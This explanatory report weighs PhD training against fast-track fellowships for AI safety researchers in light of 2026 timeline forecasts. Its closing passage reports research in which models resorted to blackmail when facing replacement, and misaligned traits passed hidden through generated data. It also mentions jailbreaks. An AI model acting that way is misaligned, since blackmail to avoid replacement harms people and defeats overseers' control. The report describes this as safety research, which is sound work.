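# Training AI safety researchers when the date of transformative AI is uncertain

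## The routes into AI safety research and the uncertain deadline

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study how trained models arrive at their outputs, and look for ways to keep control of systems that may one day outperform their makers. Governance researchers work on laws, standards and agreements between companies or states. People train in two broad ways. The slow route takes several years before full-time research and usually includes a PhD. The fast route is a fellowship or mentorship programme of a few months, followed by a research job or independent work.

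Choosing a route into AI safety research implies an assumption about when transformative AI will arrive. The term usually means AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the pace of science. A student who starts a five-year doctorate will have ten years to use it if transformative AI is fifteen years away, but may still be settling on a thesis topic when it arrives if it is only two years away. Nobody knows when it will arrive, and in 2026 the central estimates in prominent forecasts ranged from 2027 to 2050, though the forecasters were not all predicting the same thing.

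### From newcomer to supervisor

A career in AI safety research passes through four stages: newcomer, supervised junior, independent researcher and supervisor. The length of each stage varies a good deal from person to person, so the figures here are rough.

A newcomer to technical AI safety research first has to learn programming, the mathematics behind machine learning and something about the field's open problems. A working software engineer can do much of this in weeks. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a bootcamp in London, lasts four to five weeks, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of entry points into the field. It expects students to know Python and basic linear algebra, calculus and probability before they start. Someone without that background needs much longer, often an undergraduate degree.

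In the supervised stage, a junior researcher works on a real question with a more experienced person, who helps choose it and checks the work along the way. On the fast route this stage lasts only ten weeks at the ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge, twelve at MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, the largest of the technical programmes) in Berkeley and London, thirteen at LASR Labs in London, and five months at the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley. MATS also offers an extension of six to twelve months, which brings the total to between nine and fifteen months. In a doctorate the supervised stage fills most of the degree, which takes three or four years in Britain and more often five or six in the United States.

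An independent researcher can pick promising questions and scope projects without constant guidance, an ability people in the field call research taste. A PhD aims to bring the student to this point by the time of the thesis, but fellowship alumni have no fixed date for reaching it. Some keep working under guidance in a job, and a few get funding to pursue their own agendas. The MATS Residency, for example, takes up to 30 researchers a year and pays them a salary for six to 24 months of largely independent work.

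A supervisor, or senior researcher, can set a research direction and supervise others. In universities, people usually reach this level by completing a PhD and then working for some years as a postdoctoral researcher, so it can easily take eight to ten years from starting the doctorate to leading a group. Companies and non-profits can give a researcher a team as soon as they trust that person's judgement. Juniors in either setting need somebody to learn from, so mentor capacity (the number of juniors whom existing senior researchers can supervise well) limits how fast the field can grow.

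### Four ways in

A doctoral student joins a university research group and spends years on a few related questions under one main supervisor. The degree ends with a thesis that other researchers examine. Working on hard problems for that long should build judgement as well as technique.

A fellowship pairs a newcomer with a mentor for a single project, usually full-time and with a stipend, that aims to produce a paper or something similar. The acceptance rates cleverhack cites are around 3 to 10% at the selective full-time programmes and near 1.6% at the AI company Anthropic's programme, which drew more than 2,000 applications.

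In a direct hire, a company, government institute or non-profit takes someone straight into a research or engineering post, where they learn on the job. This suits people who already have a skill the employer lacks, such as experience training large models, and the employer has to provide the supervision.

People who move from another career are already experts in a field such as computer security or law, and have to learn only the part that concerns AI. Some programmes are only for them. For example, cleverhack lists M3, which pays senior security professionals to take part.

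The routes overlap. A doctoral student can spend a summer on a fellowship, and a fellow can apply for a PhD afterwards. A career changer who has already managed a research team may need much less time to become a supervisor.

### What a timeline is

In AI safety, a person's timelines are their probabilities for when transformative AI will arrive. Many people reduce these to a single year, which loses most of the information. The philosopher Toby Ord illustrates this in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* with the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who is well known for expecting AI soon. In early 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median, the year by which he thought it as likely as not to have arrived, was 2030. His 80%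 interval, which leaves a 10% chance at either end, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord finds the same shape in nearly every careful forecast, with a peak in the near future and a long tail of later dates.

Ord's own distribution is wider still, with a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 years to 100 years. He is forecasting AI that would be powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold with planners in mind, because projects that come to fruition after it are likely to be severely disrupted. That makes his definition the most useful one for a question about training, although nobody could identify the exact month in which it was met.

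### What the other forecasters are timing

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a series of milestones inside AI companies. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on two of them. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is reached, roughly, when a company would rather keep its AI and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. A Superhuman AI Researcher might not have changed anything outside the company when it first appears, but the forecasters expect it to speed up AI development so much that Top-Expert-Dominating AI follows soon after.

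The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a more demanding test for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. More than half of the institute's panel must then agree that such a system exists.

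The forecasting platform Metaculus has a question about "weakly general" AI, which about 1,800 people have answered, and another about the first general AI system. The prediction market Manifold has a copy of the second question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, with the same criteria. These require a single unified system that, among other things, reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation by text, image and audio in which human judges try to tell the machine from a person. A machine could pass this test without changing most of the economy.

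| Forecast | Event | Central estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | Simple extrapolations give mid-2027 to mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 | The range covers differences among the forecasters |
| Metaculus, 2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
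| Metaculus, 2026 | First general AI system | November 2030 | The median stood at June 2033 in October 2025 |
| Toby Ord for Forethought, 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 80% range of 3 to 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April to May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Experts: 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |

The condition in the last row matters. The median expert gives only an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Folding that in, the 25% chance by 2039 becomes about 20%, and the year of even odds moves from 2050 to somewhere in the later 2050s. (This combines medians of separate answers, so it is only a rough guide.)

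### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The early end of the range moved closer during the year. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The Automated Coder is an easier milestone, reached when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Eli Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher then jumped from about 2030 to 2027 in under three months.

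The main cause was a report by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated on 5 November that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Under their most aggressive model in August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

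Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the report's most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The estimate also relies on scores from well-specified tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such tests overstate AI's abilities because real work is messier. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that, between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could finish with 80% success grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would imply. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published the same detail. The two sides therefore rely on different measures of different companies, and both could be partly right.

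Even people who accept the direction of the update disagree about its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 unless someone had slowed development down. Leaders at Google DeepMind have updated in the same direction. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), Hassabis said in October that he expected AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, in two to three years. In late November, Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, who co-founded the laboratory with Hassabis, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

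The groups behind the late forecasts have tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions) had underestimated progress by a lot. Experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. In the institute's own survey, for example, the expert panel expected the best model to manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours in May. Most of these errors concern benchmarks and revenue, however, whereas the institute defines AGI in terms of doing people's jobs. Todd notes that forecasters who expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now were right. The institute's 2050 forecast is probably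 too late, but these errors do not show by how much.

Crowd forecasts can also shift a lot in a year. In late October 2025, the median forecast on the Metaculus question about the first general AI system (Anthony, 2020) was June 2033. The date also depends partly on decisions that nobody has made yet. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and if they got it, their own forecast would no longer apply. Someone choosing a route at the end of 2026 has good reason to take 2028 seriously without ruling out 2040.

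### Switching too early and switching too late

A fellow in the MATS cohort that starts on 19 January 2027 will finish in mid-April, whereas a student who begins a five-year PhD in autumn 2027 will finish in 2032. If the Metaculus median is right, a general AI system will arrive in the student's fourth year. Ord gives about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so the student has a little under a 4 in 5 chance of graduating first. If Lifland and colleagues are right, a Superhuman AI Researcher will exist by the end of the student's first term, and even the fellow will have had only months of useful work by then.

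Switching means moving people and money from the slow route to the fast route. A student switches by turning down a doctoral place for a fellowship, and a funder switches by cutting doctoral scholarships to pay for more fellowship places. The switch comes too early if there was still time to benefit from the slow route, and too late if transformative AI arrives while people are still in training.

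Both errors can leave the field short of senior researchers, at different times. Suppose that funders drop doctoral training in 2027 and transformative AI arrives in 2040. The first years look good, because fellowships turn out people who can start work within months. The gap opens in the mid-2030s, when the students who would have started doctorates in 2027 would have begun to lead groups of their own, and filling it takes as long as the training does. (All this assumes that fellowship alumni become senior researchers less often, or later, than people with doctorates, which is open to dispute.)

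Now suppose that funders keep funding doctorates and transformative AI arrives in 2030. Students who started in 2027 are still two years from finishing their theses. If they had taken fellowships instead, they would have done more than two years of full-time research by then, and the quickest might already have been supervising others. The field is therefore short of researchers in the last years before transformative AI arrives, and training more people afterwards comes too late to make up for it.

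## The case for long training

Supporters of the PhD believe it produces senior researchers more reliably than the fast route does, and Adam Gleave's *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024) gives their reasons most fully. Gleave did his own PhD at Berkeley and then founded FAR.AI, a non-profit that develops new agendas for AI safety research, so he is writing about a route that worked for him.

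Gleave's argument starts from AI safety's shortage of research leads, his term for people who can develop a new research agenda, explain it clearly and supervise juniors who work on it. They are largely the same people as senior researchers. Each one can make a large difference, because someone with a distinctive agenda can start an organisation around it or teach the skill to others.

Leading research means coming up with ideas, picking the best ones and deciding how to respond to the results. It also takes a strong grasp of machine learning and enough programming or mathematics to finish a project, but many people have those skills and still cannot set a direction. Gleave doubts that anyone can learn to set a direction without doing the technical work. Someone who only has ideas rarely gets far in a technical field, and people learn which ideas fail by trying many of them. He thinks this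 typically takes around five years.

A PhD offers those years of practice and a mentor, while the alternatives usually lack one of these. Independent researchers choose their own questions but mostly work alone, and few experienced people have time to advise them. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. Research engineers have managers and colleagues and learn to run experiments faster than doctoral students do, but they spend most of their time on other people's ideas, since companies often set their agendas from the top. Safety non-profits often have fixed agendas too, and many of their staff are too junior to be good mentors.

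Gleave does not conclude that most people in AI safety should do a PhD. He recommends an engineering job on a great team to anyone who wants to become a strong empirical contributor, and he sees little use for a doctorate in communications, operations or project management. Even for a future research lead, he thinks an engineering job at a top safety non-profit is probably better than a PhD in a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety. He also accepts that the field might not need new agendas. If existing approaches to AI safety are roughly good enough, the most valuable work may be implementing and scaling them, which engineers are better prepared to do.

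### How a doctorate builds judgement

A doctoral student goes through the whole research process several times, from choosing a question to designing and running experiments, writing up the results and defending them to reviewers. Gleave suggests starting with other people's ideas, under a junior professor, a postdoc or a senior student who has time to give detailed feedback. During this time the student keeps a list of ideas and turns the best into proposals of a page or two. Safety researchers can comment on whether a proposal would help, and other AI researchers on whether it is feasible. After the first year or two, the student moves on to their own projects, and later tries to connect them into an agenda.

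An adviser helps mainly by giving faster feedback. Testing an idea experimentally can easily take six months, so a student who learned only from finished projects would get about ten results in five years. An experienced adviser can often tell at once whether an idea is promising. A student who brings one idea a week hears well over 200 such judgements over those five years, along with the reasons for them. Gleave advises students to practise predicting what their adviser will say, and to do the same with other professors, postdocs and senior students. Eventually they will disagree with their adviser, which Gleave takes as a sign that they are becoming research leads.

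Skill at judging research ideas compounds, because a student who can rule out a bad idea in a week has more of the year left for good ones, and learns more from those. But an adviser's reaction to an idea is only a forecast, so the student still has to run enough experiments to find out when the adviser is wrong.

Students also need to be able to fail without losing their jobs. Gleave estimates that a PhD comes with three to five years of nearly guaranteed funding, which is enough to try at least two ambitious research agendas. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a late-2024 guide for junior AI safety researchers, says that independent grants give about as much freedom as a PhD but are short and hard to get.

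Neel Nanda, who leads an AI safety team at Google DeepMind, agrees that PhD students have this freedom. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that PhDs are often better places to learn to set a research agenda, because supervisors tend to let students work on whatever they like. Managers in industry allow this less often. Nanda's agreement is more persuasive than most because he has mentored about 50 junior researchers and has no PhD of his own to justify.

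Some doctorates limit this freedom. In the University of Cambridge's *PhD Studentship in Monitoring and Increasing LLM Safety*, the student spends the first year and a half on one of two set projects, then decides what to do next with the supervisor and the funder, Coefficient Giving. This may not be a drawback for a beginner, since Gleave himself recommends starting on other people's ideas. He also warns that many students who have freedom waste it on low-risk, incremental work.

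The most important gap in PhD training, which Gleave himself points out, is that it does very little to teach students to judge whether a result would matter for safety. It does teach them to predict whether a project will work, but a researcher with only that skill could competently lead a group in the wrong direction. Students who have colleagues interested in AI safety can practise judging what matters in reading groups. Gleave advises everyone else to look outside their university, by going to safety conferences, working from an AI safety hub or doing an internship with a safety team.

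### Bad supervisors and unhappy students

If mentoring is what makes a PhD worthwhile, a bad adviser removes much of its value. A commenter on Gleave's post thought many PhDs were worse than useless, because they teach bad methods and unclear writing and sometimes reward fraud. The commenter argued that almost any other job would prepare someone better for research than a PhD without an adviser who does honest, clear work.

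One defender of the PhD replied that students learn a lot even under a mediocre adviser. They learn to compare their method with a baseline, repeat an experiment with different random seeds and report confidence intervals. The defender often found these things missing from the work of AI safety researchers who had neither done a PhD nor had close mentoring. The defender added that students also learn from classes, postdocs, peer review and each other, and that plenty of people with flawed advisers had become fine researchers, but admitted that universities might be selecting people who would have done well anyway. The argument also supports the PhD mainly as training in careful technique, which a good employer could teach too. It is much weaker evidence that a student with a poor adviser will learn to choose good questions.

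Advisers have some reason to help. Gleave notes that other academics judge them partly by how well their students do. But another commenter, with a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, thought most advisers were too stressed to spend much time on training, and guessed that students spent less than 1% of their working time developing and evaluating research programmes. Nanda warned Wiblin that the most famous supervisors are often the worst, because they are busy and being good at research does not make someone patient with beginners. An applicant who picks a department by its reputation could therefore get very little of the weekly feedback that the argument depends on. Gleave recommends visiting the lab and asking its current students, which is easy and would identify many of the bad advisers.

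*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who quit a technical AI safety doctorate in Germany, describes what a bad PhD is like. Students often work alone on hard problems, perhaps meeting once a week with a supervisor who may not know their topic well. Months pass before anything goes right. Then reviewers reject the paper, or another group publishes the same result first. The author became unhappy and unproductive and saw the same happen to others. The author also claims that studies show PhDs harm mental health on average, but cites none.

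Gleave agrees that the mental health of doctoral students is notoriously bad. His impression is that independent researchers and staff at some safety non-profits may be just as badly off, while people in more structured jobs often do better. A commenter on his post went further and attributed many of the drawbacks to learning to lead research, whichever route someone takes. That explanation is convincing for slow feedback and repeated failure, which anyone trying new ideas will face. But an employer can fix low pay and isolation without making the research less ambitious.

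### Whether a research job teaches as much

The commenter who challenged Gleave most directly thought five years as a research engineer taught research skills about as well as most PhDs, and probably somewhat better. The commenter made an exception for Google DeepMind, based on a vague impression that its engineers had less chance to learn research than those at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Another commenter had joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree, after teaching themselves machine learning and publishing papers. They had spent substantial time there on their own research directions, with direct mentoring from a manager and advice from colleagues. This shows that an industry job can provide both things Gleave looks for in a PhD. But the commenter called their case unusual and warned against generalising from it.

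Gleave anticipates this objection and answers that most research leads at the big companies seem to have PhDs anyway. This is weak evidence for the value of the training, because employers may simply have preferred candidates with doctorates. The commenters say DeepMind required a PhD for its research scientists, though it had been relaxing the rule. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* also points out that the people leading the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic (which study what happens inside a model) have no graduate degrees. The late 2024 guide favours applying for a PhD, but says that leading a new agenda is not even the most common path for people who finish one.

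The comparison depends a great deal on the particular job. Nanda told Wiblin that some industry teams give juniors real autonomy, while others want them only as engineers or keep them to a narrow agenda. An engineer who proposes projects, sees some fail and discusses the failures with a good manager gets much the same practice as a doctoral student, on a better salary. An engineer who spends five years building other people's experiments doesn't get that practice. Gleave is probably right about what usually happens, but someone with a specific job offer can find out which kind of job it is.

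The commenters also disagreed about who could train the most researchers. One argued that universities were the only system able to produce good researchers at scale over the next few years, and that MATS was impressive but tiny. But the same commenter worried that academics willing to supervise doctoral students in AI safety kept leaving for industry. If that continues, universities will have fewer supervisors just as more students look for them. Another commenter was willing to bet that companies would train many more AI safety researchers than universities.

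### Working without the largest models

Much AI safety research concerns the most capable AI systems, which universities cannot afford to build. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* estimates that training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. Gleave told Transformer that academic computer science has no structure to support work on that scale. Students also usually cannot look inside the leading companies' models or use unreleased ones. Joining a company does not always solve this. Some employees told Transformer they had little more access than academics.

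*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* calls academics' limited computing power a medium-sized problem. Academics can often show that an idea works on a small model of around seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), but someone with a bigger budget has to like the idea enough to try it at scale. Interpretability, benchmarks, theory and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) need less computing power, and small experiments on large models are often affordable. Even so, its author regularly dropped ideas for lack of computing power, and a student who has to do that misses some of the practice that a PhD is supposed to provide.

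Yash Bhalgat, a doctoral student in computer vision at Oxford who had worked at Qualcomm and Meta, divides research topics in a similar way in *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?* (2025). He thinks a PhD makes sense for problems that benefit from long, uninterrupted focus and do not need enormous training runs, such as theory, evaluation, interpretability and safety research tied to regulation. Where progress depends on scale, as in video generation, he thinks three or four years in industry often give more relevant experience than a PhD. Much of AI safety is the kind of work he thinks suits a PhD.

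The problem gets worse if transformative AI comes soon. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* observes that an early arrival probably means something like today's best systems only needed scaling up. Academics find those systems the hardest to study. A doctoral student would then have less time and less access to the relevant models.

### When the training has to pay off

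Gleave thinks it takes about five years to become a research lead, so he finds a PhD unattractive for anyone who expects transformative AI within five years. The case for a PhD looks much stronger if transformative AI is ten years away, because the graduate would still have about five years to lead research.

One commenter objected that people often confuse "within ten years" with "in about ten years". Someone who thinks transformative AI will probably arrive within ten years may also think it could arrive next year, in which case they should start research as soon as possible. The person who replied said that someone's research need not be useful in every possible world, and that if a PhD made it three times as good, half as many years of it could still be worth more. The factor of three was a guess, but they found it plausible because a few research projects produce most of the value, so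 slightly better judgement about which projects to pursue could make a large difference.

Suppose that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in three years or in fifteen. Someone who starts research now gets either three or fifteen years of work, or nine on average. Someone who trains for five years first gets either none or ten. If training triples the quality of their work, those ten years are equivalent to thirty untrained years, and the average is fifteen. Training first gives the higher average as long as it multiplies quality by more than 1.8.

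The example assumes that a year of research is worth the same whenever someone does it. It also ignores that people improve on the job. The graduate's work has to be three times as good as that of someone who has spent the same five years doing research, which is much harder than beating a beginner, and nobody in the thread offered evidence that a PhD improves people's work that much. But counting the doctoral years as zero is too harsh because, as another commenter noted, students who write their thesis on AI safety do useful research during the PhD. The person who suggested the factor of three also thought that people motivated by the danger from AI should only do PhDs that contribute directly to AI safety.

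### Credentials, contacts and students of one's own

Some benefits of a PhD do not depend on the quality of the training. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* says that AI companies and safety organisations care little about degrees if a candidate can show good work, but that government agencies care more because they often have no other way to judge technical ability. Even *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* accepts that a doctorate can give a researcher more credibility in AI governance. For someone from abroad who wants to work in the United States, a funded PhD place is also one of the easier ways to get long-term permission to work.

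Gleave values contact with other researchers. Students who publish at the main machine learning conferences learn to persuade people outside AI safety and can help convince them that safety matters. They also get to know postdocs and fellow students who may later become collaborators.

A PhD is also normally required to become a professor. Long training could help the field most by producing professors, since each may train many researchers over a career. But if someone starts a doctorate in 2027 and takes eight to ten years to become a group leader, they will start supervising their own students between 2035 and 2037. If the first of those students take five years, they will finish between 2040 and 2042. Academic supervision therefore greatly increases the supply of senior researchers if transformative AI arrives late, but adds very little if it arrives by the early 2030s.

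### Whether the case still holds

Supervisors have continued to defend the purpose of a PhD as AI has improved. *My Lab Philosophy as a (new) Faculty* (2025) describes a PhD as training for independent researchers, who learn to define problems and manage uncertainty. In *Manifesto*, a 2026 statement to its students, an AI research lab keeps that aim but asks more of them. It wants them to assume that AI can already write the code and find the obvious improvements, and to treat its output as the starting point. The lab expects judgement and taste to remain valuable for longer than technical skill. This fits Gleave's view of what a PhD is for, although a lab that recruits doctoral students has an interest in believing it.

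Bhalgat, writing near the end of his doctorate, says that he benefited hugely from it but that a large model may now solve a student's research problem, or make it irrelevant, halfway through the degree. He still thinks the ability to turn a vague question into a workable one will last, and he advises people to spend one to three years in industry before deciding whether to apply.

Some people in industry are much less sympathetic. *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste* (Fore, February 2026) reports a warning by Jad Tarifi, a former AI leader at Google, that doctoral students could be "throwing away" years of their lives. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic with a PhD from Berkeley, warns more specifically in his talk *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene* (2025) that a student might spend two years on a project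 that AI would have let them do in three days if they had waited. He therefore recommends focused projects in fairly large teams, and admits with some horror that this discourages open-ended exploration. Gleave expects students to develop their judgement through exploration, so following this advice would protect the project from being overtaken by AI but make the training somewhat worse.

Sohl-Dickstein also expects AI to make the best few per cent of people in any line of work far more valuable for a period, by letting them do much more, before demand for them falls to almost nothing. A researcher who already has a good PhD when that period begins could benefit enormously, while a second-year student would probably miss most of it.

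The talk was prompted by a conversation with a graduate student who expected AGI in about three years, yet planned to finish a PhD, take a postdoctoral post and then look for a faculty job. Gleave's argument does not support that plan, because he finds the PhD unattractive on any timeline under five years. The argument for a PhD is much stronger for someone who shares Ord's median of 2038, if they have found a good adviser and a topic that does not depend on access to the largest models.

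## The case for fast-track programmes

Even supporters of the PhD find it unattractive for people who expect transformative AI within five years. Someone who applied to MATS by its September 2026 deadline can finish the fellowship on 10 April 2027, months before the next doctoral students enrol. Defenders of fast-track programmes believe that newcomers can do useful research almost immediately with guidance from an experienced person, and learn the rest on the job.

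### MATS from application to job

MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) describes the application process for its winter 2027 cohort in its *Frequently asked questions*. Anyone aged 18 or over can apply, with or without experience in AI safety. Applicants first choose one or more of seven tracks: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. Those who pass the first stage then apply to streams within their tracks. In each stream, one or more mentors supervise related projects on a single research agenda, so MATS compares this stage to applying to PhD supervisors.

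Evaluation takes about two months. The tests vary by stream, and MATS told applicants to its summer 2026 cohort to expect some mix of reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews. Applicants may not use language models to write any part of the application unless a test explicitly allows it. Streams and applicants then rank each other, and MATS uses both rankings to send each successful applicant a single offer. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, an analysis of how well this works, describes a typical cohort as having about 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

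Fellows normally work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks. Few of them pursue an idea entirely their own. For example, MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* describes a stream run by OpenAI's safety researchers in which most fellows will join one or two mentors on a project that fits the mentors' ongoing research. Fellows and mentors settle the project's scope in the early weeks. Fellows usually submit a research plan about halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end.

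A MATS fellow should expect to meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. That is twice the minimum Gleave thinks most people need, which is an hour every other week. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who comments on plans and helps when a project gets stuck. But at an hour a week, a fellow spends only about a dozen hours with the mentor over 12 weeks, which is very little time to learn to judge research ideas.

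The extension matters more for that. It typically begins about two weeks after the main programme, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, and lasts six or 12 months. To get in, fellows need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers assess their work from the first 12 weeks without knowing whose it is. MATS accepts around 80% of applicants. It expects extension fellows to work very independently and, according to its winter 2027 announcement, pays them $7,680 a month. Roughly three-quarters of fellows continue into the extension, which is long enough to account for about 60% of all the time fellows spend at MATS.

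Someone who takes the full extension after the winter 2027 programme will finish in spring 2028, more than a year and a half after applying. That is much shorter than a PhD, but closer to the length of a master's degree than to 12 weeks.

Fellows then look for jobs or funding. They have a piece of research to show and a mentor who knows their work, and research managers can help with applications. By MATS's own count, 75% of its pre-2026 graduates are working in AI safety or security.

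### What other fellowships offer

The AI companies now run similar programmes. At Anthropic, mentors pitch project ideas to the fellows, who pick one and develop it with the mentor. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, in which fellows can work from Berkeley or remotely. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* offers governance and policy projects as well as technical ones.

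SPAR is often an earlier step. It listed 137 projects for spring 2026, each under one or more named mentors. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts programmes by how ready an applicant should be. It places SPAR among those for people who have some context and want a first real project, and MATS, Anthropic and OpenAI in the competitive stage after that. Its author says the placements are partly guesswork.

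| Programme | Length | Pay | Mentor contact | Expected output | Entry requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, then an optional 6 or 12 months | $1,600 a week, plus housing, travel, and lunch and dinner on weekdays | At least an hour a week | Research plan and symposium presentation | Aged 18 or over |
| Anthropic | 4 months | $3,850 a week for the May and July 2026 cohorts | Close work with Anthropic researchers | Public output, such as a paper | Strong Python; no PhD or publications needed |
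| OpenAI, 2026–27 | Just under 5 months | Monthly stipend | Close work with OpenAI mentors | Paper, benchmark or dataset | References; no specific credentials |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | Seasonal round | – | Named mentors lead each project | Work on the mentor's project | Some context in the field |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks, then up to 6 months for most fellows | £6,000 to £8,000 in total, plus £2,000 for accommodation | Close work with a mentor from an outside organisation | Paper or report of 10 to 20 pages | Able to work full-time in London |

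Anthropic pays fellows more than twice as much per week as MATS, but MATS also covers housing and some meals. Anthropic also gives fellows about $15,000 a month for computing, and MATS gives up to $16,000 on technical tracks and $8,000 on the others. These budgets would be a large improvement for a doctoral student who keeps dropping ideas for lack of computing power.

OpenAI gives its fellows credits to use its models but no access to its internal systems. Anthropic's fellows mainly use open-source models and public interfaces, according to the copy of the programme's terms in the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. Fellows at both companies can afford larger experiments than most students and can ask their mentors which problems matter, but they mostly study models that outsiders could study too.

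Newcomers to governance can also apply to GovAI, a research organisation whose fellows spend three months on a project under an expert's guidance. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) says the fellowship is for people early in their careers and for established professionals who are new to AI governance. According to the *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), some fellows chose topics that were entirely new to them, while others extended earlier work.

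### Evidence of good work in place of a degree

Employers in machine learning and AI safety care little about degrees if a candidate can show good work, and *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* argues that a doctorate is only one place to produce it. Other places include an internship, a fellowship or an engineering job that gradually turns into research. cleverhack found that most of the structured ways into the field explicitly require neither a PhD nor publications in machine learning.

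Getting in without any research is much harder than these terms suggest. Introducing *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, his Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd, Nathan Labenz says that MATS in practice requires some tangible research output. For example, the applicant who wrote *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) had one reference from a manager at a red-teaming internship and another from a professor with whom the applicant had produced a first-author conference paper as a first-year student. The applicant didn't need a doctorate to get either reference, although the second came from a university.

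A newcomer with no such record may have to do a programme like SPAR before applying to MATS, and may have to apply more than once. The selective programmes accept 10% of applicants or less, so this could easily add a year. A fair comparison with a PhD has to include that year, but the fast route is still several years shorter.

*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* also makes a point in favour of universities. An AI safety organisation that loses one applicant will usually hire someone else who cares about AI safety, whereas a doctoral student may take a place from someone with no interest in it. The same reasoning applies to fellowships. When thousands of people apply for a few dozen places, each successful applicant adds only the difference between their work and what the next candidate would have done. The fast route is best for people who are clearly better than that candidate. Someone only slightly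 better could add more AI safety research by taking a PhD place, even though a PhD takes longer.

### What newcomers have produced

Anthropic's best evidence for the fast route is the work its fellows have done in four months. In one project, they gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, and it developed the same preference, although the numbers contained no reference to owls. The same happened with misaligned behaviour, and careful filtering of the data did not stop it. The effect occurred only when teacher and student started from the same base model. This matters for safety because developers often train one model on another's output, and they might not detect a dangerous tendency being passed on even if they inspect the data.

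Other fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced being replaced or had conflicting goals. An earlier fellow developed a method that needs only a handful of examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Anthropic says this method became a key part of the safeguards on its more dangerous models.

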